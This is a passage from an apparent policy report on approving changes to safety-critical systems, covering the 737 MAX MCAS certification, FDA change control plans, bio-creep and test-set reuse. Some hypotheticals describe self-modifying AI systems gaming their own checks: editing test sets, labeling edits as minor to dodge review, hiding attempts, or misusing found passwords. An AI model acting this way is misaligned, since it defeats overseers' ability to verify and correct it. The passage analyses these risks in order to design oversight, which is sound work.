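The 737 MAX was certified under the changed product rule as the latest version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Its new MCAS function pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes the original version, which could act only at high speed and only when both the G-force and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) passed set limits. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. After test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees.

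The effect of this redesign depended on how fast pilots would react if MCAS activated by mistake. Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, sets out the assumption. Pilots would respond correctly within 4 seconds, and MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would have moved

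0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees

which a pilot should have been able to overcome. At the same rate, the original limit would have stopped the movement after 0.6 / 0.27 ≈ 2.2 seconds, and a slow pilot would have faced no more of it than a quick one. With the new limit, a single activation could continue for 2.5 / 0.27 ≈ 9.3 seconds. The redesign made the aircraft's safety depend much more on the pilot's speed, and MCAS could also activate repeatedly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the FAA's guidance on reaction times, and it cites several in which pilots took far longer.

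The calculation is easy, but a reviewer needs the new limit, the rate and the reaction time together to do it. Boeing spread its description of MCAS across several documents, many of them revisions of documents for the previous 737. It presented each change and its affected areas separately and analyzed most failures one change or subsystem at a time.

Boeing's choice of words also made MCAS look less new. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing employees agreed in 2013 to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. They were concerned that emphasizing its novelty might bring "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee whom the company had authorized to do certification work for the FAA accepted the plan. Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS by name to the FAA and others, and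 had expressly called it new. The committee acknowledges that MCAS was technically part of Speed Trim. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but Boeing's description gave the agency little reason to examine it closely.

The FAA and Boeing produced 88 issue papers on the aircraft to record how they settled novel or disputed points, but none dealt specifically with MCAS. Members of the joint review believed that FAA engineers would probably have required one if they had known the details, and that it would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to control pitch. These are judgments in hindsight, though the reviewers had spent two weeks examining Boeing's certification documents. The FAA did not analyze MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the first crash, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

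A stricter threshold would also have needed people to do the extra reviews. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 24 engineers for all of the company's aircraft programs, while the Boeing unit that acted for the FAA had about 1,500 staff.

The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and none of the changes affected them, so they fell outside a review of the change and the areas it affected. But MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings activated it on both of the flights that crashed. The joint review recommended that regulators also examine "areas affecting a change". An impact analysis usually traces how an altered part affects whatever uses its output. Here the danger came from an input to the new function, because a sensor fault became much more serious once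 MCAS acted on the reading.

The reviewers concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the changed product rule. They found the rule effective for discrete changes but inadequate for cumulative effects, system interactions, and human factors. They also criticized the guidance on substantial changes for focusing on large structural alterations and omitting software and crew roles. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process and that the process had limitations. Congress responded with a law requiring extensive changes to delegation, formal safety management systems at manufacturers, and updated guidance on human factors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*.

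The joint review proposed reversing the burden of proof in the changed product rule, so that manufacturers would assume a change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew, until they had shown otherwise. That would make each change more expensive, but it would have brought the sensors into the review of MCAS.

### Where the assumptions fail for the hospital alarm

All these tests assume that changes arrive as separate items and that a person classifies each one. In practice, they also rely on larger edits tending to have larger effects, because reviewers with limited time look hardest at what seems large. That link was already weak in MCAS, where one of the most important changes simply increased a numerical limit.

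When engineers retrain the hospital alarm, the connection largely disappears. Retraining can alter nearly every weight in the model while its behavior stays almost the same, and changing a single number, the score at which the alarm sounds, can make it miss many more patients. The IEC 61508 procedure also becomes much less useful for distinguishing between updates, because every retraining on new data returns the engineers to the same early phase. The other two assumptions still hold as long as the manufacturer controls the model. If the alarm relied on another company's model, its behavior could change without any action by the hospital, as Khan and Saeed point out, and the manufacturer might not know there was a change to classify.

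The self-retraining alarm also removes the person who would review each change. Its monthly updates are still separate events, but each may seem minor compared with the previous month's version. A partial remedy, similar to the FAA's method of adding up weight increases, is to compare every update with the last version that people approved. Reviewing the retraining procedure in advance also helps, but the procedure can't easily detect that an assumption behind its approval has failed. If the ward begins to admit children, the software will detect this only if someone has designed it to check patients' ages.

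All three assumptions fail for the self-rewriting alarm. One edit to the retraining code may have no effect until the next round of training, and its full effect may appear only several rounds later, mixed with the effects of other edits. A reviewer then has no single change to assess. Nor can the reviewer rely on an edit's size or description. The filter that drops dialysis patients from the test set could be one line of code described as "remove noisy records", which would sound like routine maintenance.

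Letting the alarm classify its own edits would create a conflict of interest like Boeing's, even without any intent to deceive. Suppose edits labeled "minor" take effect immediately while those labeled "major" wait for review. Versions that label more of their edits as minor will change faster and leave more descendants. If the labeling rule can itself be edited, selection will favor a lenient one.

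### Classifying by measured behavior or by reach

One alternative is to ignore the edit and measure what it does. The manufacturer runs the old and new versions on the same *n* cases and counts those that only the old version gets right (*b*) and those that only the new version gets right (*c*). Then

net change = (c − b) / n and disagreement = (b + c) / n

Suppose the old and new versions of a model each catch 900 of 1,000 recorded deteriorations, but the new one misses 60 that the old one caught and catches 60 that the old one missed. The net change is zero, but the result differs in 120 of the 1,000 cases, or 12 percent. If most of the 60 newly missed patients are on dialysis, reviewers should know before the release. Thresholds for both the net change and the number of changed results, set for the whole ward and for important groups of patients, would help the manufacturer decide whether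 a new approval is needed far more than a count of altered weights would.

For the alarm that engineers retrain, this comparison repairs the broken assumption fairly well. It would also reveal a supplier's unannounced update if the manufacturer repeated it regularly. But it can only find differences that the test cases bring out. The joint review of the 737 MAX had no concerns about the high-speed version of MCAS in normal operation without failures. A behavioral test of the alarm would therefore need cases with faults, such as loose electrodes and missing readings.

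The self-retraining alarm can apply the same threshold automatically and stop for human review when an update exceeds it. For this to work, the test cases need correct answers from outside the ward's own feedback loop, such as from clinicians who review a sample of records. For the self-rewriting alarm, measured behavior can't be the only criterion, because an edit can change how that behavior is measured.

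Classifying changes by reach, meaning what they could alter directly or through later updates, avoids that problem. Any edit that can reach the evaluator, the updater, the permissions or the archive of earlier versions needs outside approval, no matter how small it is or how well it scores. The dialysis filter would count as a major change because it writes to the test set. Software outside the alarm can enforce this rule with ordinary file permissions and doesn't have to analyze the edit. The rule will also require approval for harmless changes, such as a corrected comment in the test code, but that seems acceptable if people rarely need to change the evaluator.

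Indirect reach is harder to handle. If the model that reads patients' signals also writes the retraining code, any change to its weights can affect the code it writes next, so every monthly retraining counts as major and the threshold no longer separates major changes from minor ones. Developers can avoid this by using one model to detect deterioration and another to propose edits, with no shared weights or memory. They would have to choose this design before the first approval. Such separation is less practical for a general-purpose agent in which one model handles every task, so the protection has to come from permissions enforced outside the agent.

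Reviewers also have to judge an edit's reach by the system that results, together with related earlier edits. For example, people might approve an edit that makes the test script read its exclusion rules from a settings file, seeing it as sensible tidying. A later edit to that file would look like a change of settings, although it could remove patients from the test. The FAA's practice of grouping related changes would catch this if reviewers updated the list of protected items after the first edit. They would also need to trace dependencies backward, as the joint review recommended for aircraft. Once the exclusion rules use the hospital's diagnosis codes, a clerk's coding error can change who is in the test without anyone editing the alarm.

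## Approving future changes in advance: the medical-device model

Reviewing each change after it is made is slow. A manufacturer that can describe changes beforehand can instead submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA then reviews the planned changes, and the method for making and testing them, when it reviews the device.

### What the law allows

Section 515C of U.S. law authorizes these plans both for devices that need full premarket approval and for devices cleared as substantially equivalent to another. For the first kind, the FDA may approve a plan of changes that would otherwise require a supplemental application. A plan for the second kind must also preserve the equivalence. In both cases, the device must be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't get an inadequate device approved by promising to improve it. The FDA may require a plan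 to include labeling, performance requirements, and notification if the device stops working as intended.

Another clause limits how far unreviewed changes can spread to other products. If a company has retrained its alarm six times under a plan, a competitor seeking clearance can claim equivalence only to the version the FDA originally cleared or approved, because the agency has never examined the latest one. That latest version becomes eligible for comparison only if its maker gets it cleared in a new submission.

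The FDA first proposed such plans for AI in 2019, more than three years before Congress passed Section 515C. It published draft guidance in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found few differences between the two apart from a broader title, which refers to AI in general rather than only to machine learning. The agency reissued the guidance on August 18, 2025, and again seems to have changed little of substance. The FDA's summary of the reissue describes the same three parts of a plan, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) lists the same routes to market. *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025) reported that the agency had removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The December text had cited the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and taken its definition of AI from an executive order.

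### The three parts of a plan

In the December 2024 text, the FDA recommends that a plan contain a Description of Modifications, a Modification Protocol and an Impact Assessment.

The *Description of Modifications* lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make and the reason for each. The FDA recommends limiting the number of changes and making each specific enough to test. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make each change, whether people or software will implement it, and whether all devices will receive the same version or each hospital will receive its own. Many suitable changes improve measured performance by retraining the model on more data of the same kind. A plan can also cover new sources of data, such as a different brand of monitor, and limited new types of input, such as the patient's age. Some changes to how the device is used may also qualify, such as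 a version for a group of patients for whom there was previously too little data. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

The *Modification Protocol* describes how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four components, and the FDA suggests a table that links every listed change to the manufacturer's methods for each component. The hospital alarm entries below are illustrative.

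| Component | What the manufacturer settles in advance | Possible entry for the hospital alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Where new data come from, who decides the right answers, and how test data stay separate from development | Records from 12 hospitals; two clinicians label each case; a separate team holds the test set |
| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what starts a retraining | Weights only; retrain after 5,000 new patient stays |
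| Performance evaluation | Measures, statistical tests and pass marks | Significantly fewer false alarms; sensitivity within 2 points of the baseline, overall and for dialysis patients |
| Update procedures | How the change reaches the devices, how users learn of it, and how the manufacturer monitors it | Install between patients; brief ward staff; review missed deteriorations every month |

The FDA expects manufacturers to compare each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version, which helps catch small losses that add up over many updates. It also asks whether they have criteria for rolling back an update. If a new version fails its tests, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release the change. The manufacturer may test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. A team that wants to release an update could abuse this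 exception, since it has an incentive to find such a cause.

The *Impact Assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately. The manufacturer then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination. If a plan lists *k* changes, and the manufacturer may make or skip each one, there are

k(k − 1)/2 pairs of changes and 2ᵏ possible versions

Three changes can be combined into 3 pairs and give 8 possible versions, depending on which are made, so a manufacturer can examine each one. Twenty changes give 190 pairs and more than a million versions. The FDA does not make this calculation, but the growth in combinations is a good reason to keep the list short.

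### The hospital alarm under its plan

The FDA's plan for the hospital alarm lists only retraining to reduce false alarms. The reduction must be statistically significant, and sensitivity must stay within the non-inferiority margin. The FDA gives no value for the margin, so this example uses the earlier figure of 2 percentage points. If tests show a statistically significant drop in false alarms and a 95 percent confidence interval of −1.1 to +1.5 points for the change in sensitivity, the alarm passes, because even the largest plausible loss is within the margin. The manufacturer then updates the label, informs users, documents the change and releases it. If the interval ran from −2.6 to +0.4 points, the alarm would fail, even though the best estimate would be a loss of only 1.1 points.

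In another of the FDA's scenarios, retraining improves neither measure, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. An earlier warning might help patients more than fewer false alarms would. The manufacturer still needs a new submission before it can add this ability to the device's stated uses, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

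The existing tests would not be enough. To score a prediction, the manufacturer has to decide how far ahead a warning can come and still count as correct, and how to count patients who stay stable after staff respond to a warning.

The FDA is equally strict in its other examples. One device checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, and its maker trains it on the same images to find collapsed lungs. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but it needs a new submission because the plan did not include it. In an example about ventilator settings, the plan lists the change, but the manufacturer has to use a different standard for deciding which answers are right. That also requires a new submission because the manufacturer no longer follows the protocol the FDA reviewed.

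### Automatic updates and changes to the plan

The FDA is more cautious about updates that software installs by itself. It will consider plans that include them, but notes that they add complexity and encourages manufacturers to discuss them with the agency before applying. It also suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails that define the range of automatic updates", but doesn't specify them. In each of its six worked examples, the manufacturer makes the change. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI devices on the market are generally locked.

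Useful boundaries for the self-retraining alarm would cover more than the test score. The manufacturer could require new data to come only from adults on the approved types of monitor, which would stop the updates if the ward began to admit children. It could also limit how far the alarm threshold may move. As with the limit on changed results, an update that crossed either boundary would wait for human review.

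Changes to the plan itself generally need a new submission, because the FDA expects them to affect safety or effectiveness significantly. The agency recommends that manufacturers summarize the proposed changes and, where practical, mark them on a copy of the old plan. The self-rewriting alarm's edit to its test set would need a new submission, because dropping dialysis patients changes the protocol's data management. The manufacturer would need authorization however much the score improved.

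A device that departs from the plan would generally count as adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell across state lines, and the FDA can seek to seize it or obtain an injunction. A manufacturer can decide not to make a listed change without departing from the plan.

### How manufacturers have used the plans

Few AI devices have a plan so far. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, describes a research letter in JAMA Health Forum by Patryk Dabek and colleagues. They searched FDA databases and found 794 AI-enabled devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4 percent) had a plan. The FDA authorized the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023.

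Dabek and colleagues also checked what information was available about each plan. They found a list of modifications for 90 percent of the plans, a modification protocol for 83 percent, a way of notifying users for 74 percent and an impact assessment for 72 percent. All four were available for 72 percent, which leaves about 12 plans with at least one missing. The researchers relied on FDA databases, and the FDA may have reviewed information that it didn't publish. Either way, hospitals can't check whether an update followed a protocol they have never seen.

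The letter calls low use of the plans a possible "missed opportunity" and says the barriers are still unidentified. Timing may partly explain the low use, because the final guidance appeared only in the last month of the study's second year. Some manufacturers may also not be planning changes that would require a new submission.

Fibresolve is one published example of software updated under a plan. It reads chest CT scans to help doctors identify idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorized it together with the plan in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the update to version 2. The paper lists the software's maker, IMVARIA, among its affiliations. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced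 vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these are missing, the software uses version 1.

The developers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. None of the 300 were in the training data. The plan set a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
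|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity (share of patients without the disease correctly ruled out) | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily, since neither interval comes close to a loss of 10 points. The evidence that it is better than version 1 is weaker. The versions disagreed on 10 of the 300 patients and, judging by the reported percentages, version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11 percent of the time. In patients whose lung function was well preserved, both versions found only 11.8 percent of cases, so the new inputs did not help detect the milder disease that is hardest to see on a scan.

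The margin was generous, because version 1 found only 34 of the 83 cases. A loss of 10 percentage points would mean missing about eight more patients, nearly a quarter of those it found. The developers based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance. With that method, a smaller original study would produce a wider interval and so allow a looser test for every later version. Basing the margin on how many missed cases are acceptable for patient safety would avoid this problem.

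Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, because differences between patients cancel out. But the scans were collected between 2005 and 2018, so the test provides little evidence about current scanners. If the developers keep testing on these patients for versions 3 and 4, they may begin to design for this set. The FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent that.

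### Predetermined changes in EU law

Afdideh and colleagues explain that to use the AI Act's exemption for predetermined changes, a provider must describe them in the system's technical documentation. They add that no EU law yet sets up an equivalent of the FDA's procedure for reviewing plans for such changes. The exemption is also incomplete for medical devices, which must comply with both the AI Act and the older Medical Device Regulation. Retraining the hospital alarm could be exempt under the AI Act but still require a new assessment as a significant change under the device regulation.

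In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans to the device regulation. Manufacturers would submit them with the original application, as in the United States. The proposal is not yet law, and Freyer and colleagues think adoption is likely in 2027 or 2028. They welcome the plans but want guidance on what evidence and monitoring a plan requires, and on what should trigger a reassessment when a change falls outside the plan.

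### Turning a plan into decisions

A plan can meet all the formal requirements and still leave staff unsure what to do with a particular update. Afdideh and colleagues argue that US and EU rules don't settle which measurements should trigger an update or a rollback, what level of performance is acceptable, how to detect a change in the data, or what records to keep. They propose AEGIS, software that applies a manufacturer's decisions on these matters to each new version of a model.

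AEGIS checks a new version in a fixed order. If sensitivity is below an absolute safety limit, it rejects the version. If performance is below a less severe limit, or has dropped too far from a fixed reference, it sends the version to clinicians. If the incoming data have shifted moderately, it gives conditional approval. Otherwise, it approves the version. A separate alarm indicates whether the version already in use is at risk.

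The researchers tried this on a model that uses hospital records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They retrained it ten times and tested every version on the same 4,067 patients. From the sixth retraining on, they deliberately introduced problems to see whether AEGIS would respond as intended.

| Retraining | New data | Sensitivity | Data shift (0 to 1) | Decision on new version | Alarm for version in use |
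|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Same hospital | 0.742–0.753 | 0.000 | Approve | No |
| 6 | Another hospital | 0.809 | 0.412 | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | Clean batch, but other-hospital data mixed into the training set | 0.702 | 0.000 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | Small batch with extreme values | 0.697 | 1.000 | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Clean batch | 0.824 | 0.029 | Approve | No |
| 10 | Large batch with corrupted labels and readings | 0.428 | 1.000 | Reject | Yes |

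The seventh retraining shows why a fixed reference is useful. Its sensitivity of 0.702 was above both limits, but it was 0.021 below the original model's 0.723, which exceeded the researchers' tolerance of 0.015. The eighth version's sensitivity was lower still, at 0.697, and by the same rule it should also have gone to clinicians, but AEGIS approved it. The researchers report that it passed all the checks, and they present the combination of approval and alarm as useful because a risk to the version in use strengthens the case for replacing it. That reasoning doesn't explain why a larger drop in sensitivity received less scrutiny. Manufacturers that automate a plan would need to test the decision rules as carefully as the model.

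The choice of measure also matters. The area under the ROC curve, a common summary of performance, measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. It was 0.912 for the tenth version, barely lower than for the others, but sensitivity had fallen sharply to 0.428. A plan that set a pass mark only for the area under the curve could have allowed the release of a model that missed more than half of the sepsis cases.

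The researchers also tested the shift detector on real differences between two hospitals. With batches of at least 500 patients, it recognized data from the other hospital every time and raised no false alarms on batches from the same hospital. It was less reliable with small batches. An intensive care unit that admits 50 patients a month would need ten months to collect 500, so a monthly check on a single ward could miss a real shift. Because the detector checks only the inputs, it also would not detect a change in what the same readings mean, as in the hospital alarm's feedback problem.

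### The objection that plans cover only foreseeable changes

Freyer and colleagues argue that these plans don't resolve the conflict between rules written for devices and AI systems designed to evolve in use. A plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can anticipate when applying, and changes to innovative AI are often impossible to anticipate. Their examples are diagnostic models that keep learning from new data and agents that search databases whose contents change. They add that in the United States, a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept.

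The argument for keeping the limit is that a reviewer can approve a change in advance only by knowing what evidence will decide whether it goes ahead. When the FDA authorized the hospital alarm, it could judge whether a comparison of false alarms and sensitivity was adequate, but it had no basis for judging a prediction function that nobody had thought of. For a similar reason, the FDA generally excludes changes to a device's stated medical uses, most of which it believes would be difficult to assess in advance. Approving a plan that allowed any improvement the manufacturer might discover would amount to trusting the manufacturer.

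The limit is also less strict than it sounds, because the FDA requires manufacturers to foresee only the kind of change, the method and the test. They don't have to foresee the weights that retraining will produce, which nobody can do. A plan could therefore allow a fairly general repair, such as retraining whenever sensitivity falls for any group of patients, as long as the test measures every group that matters.

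This reply seems right for new abilities, which bring risks that the old tests were not designed to find. It is less convincing for urgent repairs. If a hospital's new brand of sensor makes the alarm miss deteriorations, and the plan doesn't mention sensors, patients may remain at risk while the manufacturer prepares an application. The remedy is a faster review of corrections, because allowing unlisted changes in general would also let through updates that are not repairs.

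### Listing changes for a system that finds its own

The self-retraining alarm fits this model well because it makes the same kind of change by the same method every month. A general-purpose agent that rewrites its own skills and tools is harder to cover, but parts of what it does can still be listed for approval in advance.

For an office agent that writes small programs to handle invoices, the plan could allow new programs that read files in one folder and write to another, without internet access. Before using a new program, the agent would have to run it on 500 past invoices in an isolated copy of the system, and a test outside the agent's control would compare the results with the correct ones. Nobody would need to foresee what the programs will look like, because the permissions limit the harm they can do and the test covers their only task. A program that emails suppliers would fall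 outside the plan and need a person's approval.

This approach becomes less useful as the range of tasks grows. The manufacturer can write a good test for invoices because it knows what a correct invoice looks like. If an agent finds new kinds of work to do, nobody can write a test for that work until it exists. The agent's most valuable discoveries would each need a separate approval, like the alarm's ability to predict instability.

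The manufacturer in that example also noticed the new ability, but an agent's developers may not, since tests for one skill needn't reveal another. An unnoticed ability in the alarm would probably do little harm, because clinicians use the device for the purposes on its label. An agent, however, can use abilities outside its approved purposes. If it learns to find passwords in old emails while sorting invoices, it might use them in its next task. A plan for an agent therefore has to limit what the agent can access, since a list of approved purposes would not restrain it.

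Changes also need to be assessed in combination, because two of an agent's skills can be harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, one skill might save customers' addresses in a shared folder for a mailing list, and another might publish any file placed in that folder. Testing each skill separately would miss the leak. An Impact Assessment for three changes is manageable, but an agent that adds 20 skills in a week could combine them in over a million ways.

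For changes that can't go on a list, developers could let an isolated copy of the agent experiment freely and submit only its useful discoveries for approval. The proposed EU reform includes similar "regulatory sandboxes" for medical devices, in which manufacturers and regulators test new products together for a limited time. Freyer and colleagues consider them suitable for testing adaptive algorithms but not for authorizing technology on a large scale. Review would also limit how quickly the agent could adopt its discoveries. If the copy made 30 useful discoveries a month and reviewers could assess five, the backlog would grow by 25 a month. Reviewers could not always assess the most valuable discoveries first, because later ones may depend on earlier ones. Rejecting an early change could also mean discarding everything the agent had built on it.

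## Testing a change, and how small losses add up

Whether a change goes through a plan or a fresh review, someone has to compare the new version with an old one. The choice of old version matters because a rule that looks strict for one update can let a system get much worse over ten.

### Regression tests and non-inferiority tests

*Regression testing* means rerunning earlier tests after a change to check that what worked before still works. If engineers fix the landing-gear warning so that it handles a brief loss of the altimeter signal, they rerun the tests that check whether it sounds below 500 feet and stays silent above. When the full set takes too long, they use the impact analysis to choose which tests to repeat. Each test has a definite right answer, so a single new failure is enough to stop the release.

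That rule would block nearly every retrained model. In the earlier comparison of two equally sensitive models, the new one missed 60 deteriorations that the old one had caught. The manufacturer can still require a perfect score on a few critical cases, such as patients whose blood oxygen collapses. It relies on the non-inferiority margin for the rest.

A *non-inferiority test* puts the burden of proof on the new version. An ordinary significance test assumes that the two versions are equal until the data show a difference, so a test with too few patients would tend to find nothing wrong. A non-inferiority test assumes that the new version is worse by at least the margin *m*, and the version passes only if the data rule that out. Suppose both versions judge the same *n* cases, and *b* and *c* are again the numbers that only the old version and only the new version get right. The new version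 passes if

(c − b)/n − 1.96 √(b + c)/n > −m

The left side is the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the change. With 60 cases each way out of 1,000, it comes to −2.1 percentage points, so the new version narrowly fails a 2-point margin even though it caught exactly as many deteriorations as the old one. The test was too small. To give an equally good version an 80 percent chance of passing, the manufacturer needs about

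n = (1.96 + 0.84)² D/m²

cases, where D is the share on which the versions disagree. With D at 12 percent, that is about 2,350 deteriorations. A ward that sees 20 a month would need almost ten years to collect them, so in practice the manufacturer has to pool records from many hospitals or accept a wider margin.

### How accepted losses add up

Suppose the alarm starts at 90 percent sensitivity, and each update has to stay within 2 points of the previous version. Ten accepted updates can then take it to

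90 − 10 × 2 = 70 percent

If every update has to stay within 2 points of the original instead, the floor remains at 88 percent however many updates there are.

The fall to 70 percent is a worst case, because a version that really is 2 points worse has only about a 2.5 percent chance of passing each test. A version that is 1 point worse passes more easily, about 29 percent of the time with 2,350 cases and 12 percent disagreement, and about 80 percent with four times as many cases. A larger test doesn't prevent this decline, because the rule permits a 1-point loss and a more precise test is more likely to show that the loss is within the limit. Ten updates that each lose 1 point would leave the alarm at 80 percent.

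A fixed reference has a different weakness. If good updates raise the alarm's sensitivity to 95 percent, a bad one could bring it back down to 89 and still pass against the original. The FDA's double comparison, with the original and the previous version, would catch that drop. Even with both comparisons, sensitivity could slip from 95 to 93, 91 and 89 percent in three permitted steps. Only a comparison with every approved version would prevent that. The FDA's guidance allows for such a comparison, since the agency also asks how manufacturers will test against "previously validated versions, including the original version".

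| New version must stay within 2 points of | Floor after ten updates from 90% | Floor after a rise to 95% and ten more updates |
|---|---|---|
| The previous version | 70% | 75% |
| The original | 88% | 88%, possibly in one step |
| Both | 88% | 88%, in steps of at most 2 points |
| Every approved version | 88% | 93% |

### The bio-creep study

Statisticians call this kind of decline *bio-creep*. The term comes from drug trials, in which a series of new drugs can each be slightly worse than the one before. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated it for medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). At each time step, a developer proposes a new model, and an automatic policy decides whether to approve it using patient data that arrive after the proposal. An acceptable model must be non-inferior to its reference on both sensitivity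 and specificity, with a margin of 5 points, and better on at least one of them.

Requiring each change to bring an improvement does not prevent bio-creep. In one simulation, each proposal made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated between proposals. Each step was acceptable by itself, but after two steps both measures were 1.25 points lower.

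The researchers compared six policies and ran each simulation 50 times. The table gives the average sensitivity of the last approved model in three of the simulations.

| Policy | Rule | Proposals get steadily worse | Proposals improve, then alternately worsen and improve | Training data grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Keep the first model | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 |
| Blind | Approve everything | Not reported | 0.711 | 0.958 |
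| Baseline | Compare with the first model | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.958 |
| Reset | Compare with the last approved model | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.956 |
| BAC | Compare with all approved models, within an error budget | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.952 |
| BABR | As BAC, but proven improvements add to the budget | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.954 |

The Reset policy lost 7 points in the simulation where proposed updates got steadily worse. The Baseline policy did badly in the next simulation because it compared updates with the first model, which was so weak that nearly any update could pass. It approved about 42 updates, including many that undid earlier gains. The BAC and BABR policies avoided both problems.

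BAC stands for "bad approval count". A bad approval is one in which the new model is unacceptable compared with *any* model approved before it. The policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window of 15 time steps to at most 0.2. To do so, it tests each proposal at its own error level αₜ and chooses the levels so that, within the window,

Σ αₜ ≤ 0.2

Once a proposal leaves the window, its share of the budget becomes available again. The policy compares each proposal with the approved models, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first failure. To be approved, a bad proposal must therefore pass its comparison with the first model it is unacceptable against, which happens with probability at most αₜ. This means the policy doesn't have to divide αₜ among the comparisons.

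BABR controls the ratio of bad approvals to "benchmarks", which are models shown to be better than the previous benchmark. Each new benchmark adds to the error budget. Feng and colleagues counted benchmarks rather than approvals because a developer could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two nearly equal models.

This caution delays improvements. When growing training data made the models better, all the policies except Fixed ended at about the same sensitivity. Averaged over the whole run, however, sensitivity was 0.825 under BAC and BABR, compared with 0.922 when every update went through, which is a real loss for the patients treated in the meantime.

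The guarantees also depend on stable conditions. In another simulation, performance rose and fell in cycles, and proposals that were worse on average looked better at certain times. BAC ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for the unchanged first model. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that the earlier controls work only if the data distribution stays the same, and looks for policies that can cope with shifts.

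Even in stable conditions, Feng and colleagues found no policy that could control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest experts might do a full analysis every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy. This would suit the self-retraining alarm, because experts could notice a change in the ward's patients that the policy would mishandle.

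### Many candidates and one test set

An automated updater can propose far more changes than a team of engineers. Suppose each unacceptable change has a 5 percent chance of passing, and the results are independent of each other. The chance that at least one of *N* unacceptable changes passes is

1 − 0.95ᴺ

which is 64 percent for 20 changes and 99 percent for 100. Real candidates are seldom independent. If they come from the same parent version and face the same test cases, they tend to pass or fail together, and the chance of at least one bad approval may be lower. The expected number of bad approvals is the same either way, at one in 20 or five in 100.

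A simple correction is to divide the permitted error by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each faces a 0.25 percent error level, and the chance of any bad approval stays at or below 5 percent even if the results are related. To keep the same chance of approving a good change, the manufacturer needs roughly twice as many test cases, or nearly three times as many for 100 candidates. That increase is modest, and counting the candidates accurately is harder. If an agent tries 100 edits against the test and submits the best one, reviewers see one candidate, but the correction has to allow for 100. The count should therefore come from a log kept by the test system, so that the agent can't omit any attempts.

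Picking the candidate with the highest score introduces a further error. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true sensitivity of 90 percent, and each is tested on its own sample of 1,000 deteriorations. The best of them will score about 92.4 percent on average. This apparent gain is due entirely to luck, but it is larger than the whole 2-point margin. Testing the winner again on new cases removes this error.

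Reusing a test set has a similar effect over time, because each result gives the developer some information about the cases in it. A worst-case calculation shows how much this could matter. After *k* pass-or-fail results, a developer who adjusts the model in response can have arrived at any of up to 2ᵏ different models. For the test to be reliable for all of them at once, with 95 percent confidence, the allowance for overestimating a model's performance has to be

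e = √((k ln 2 + ln 20)/2n)

With 1,000 test cases, the allowance is 3.9 points before any reuse, 7.5 points after 12 results and 19 points after 100. If the developer sees the exact score each time instead of a pass or fail, the allowance after 12 results is about 21 points. Engineers rarely overfit a test set anywhere near this efficiently, but software that searches directly for higher scores might come closer, and hiding the scores is an easy precaution against that.

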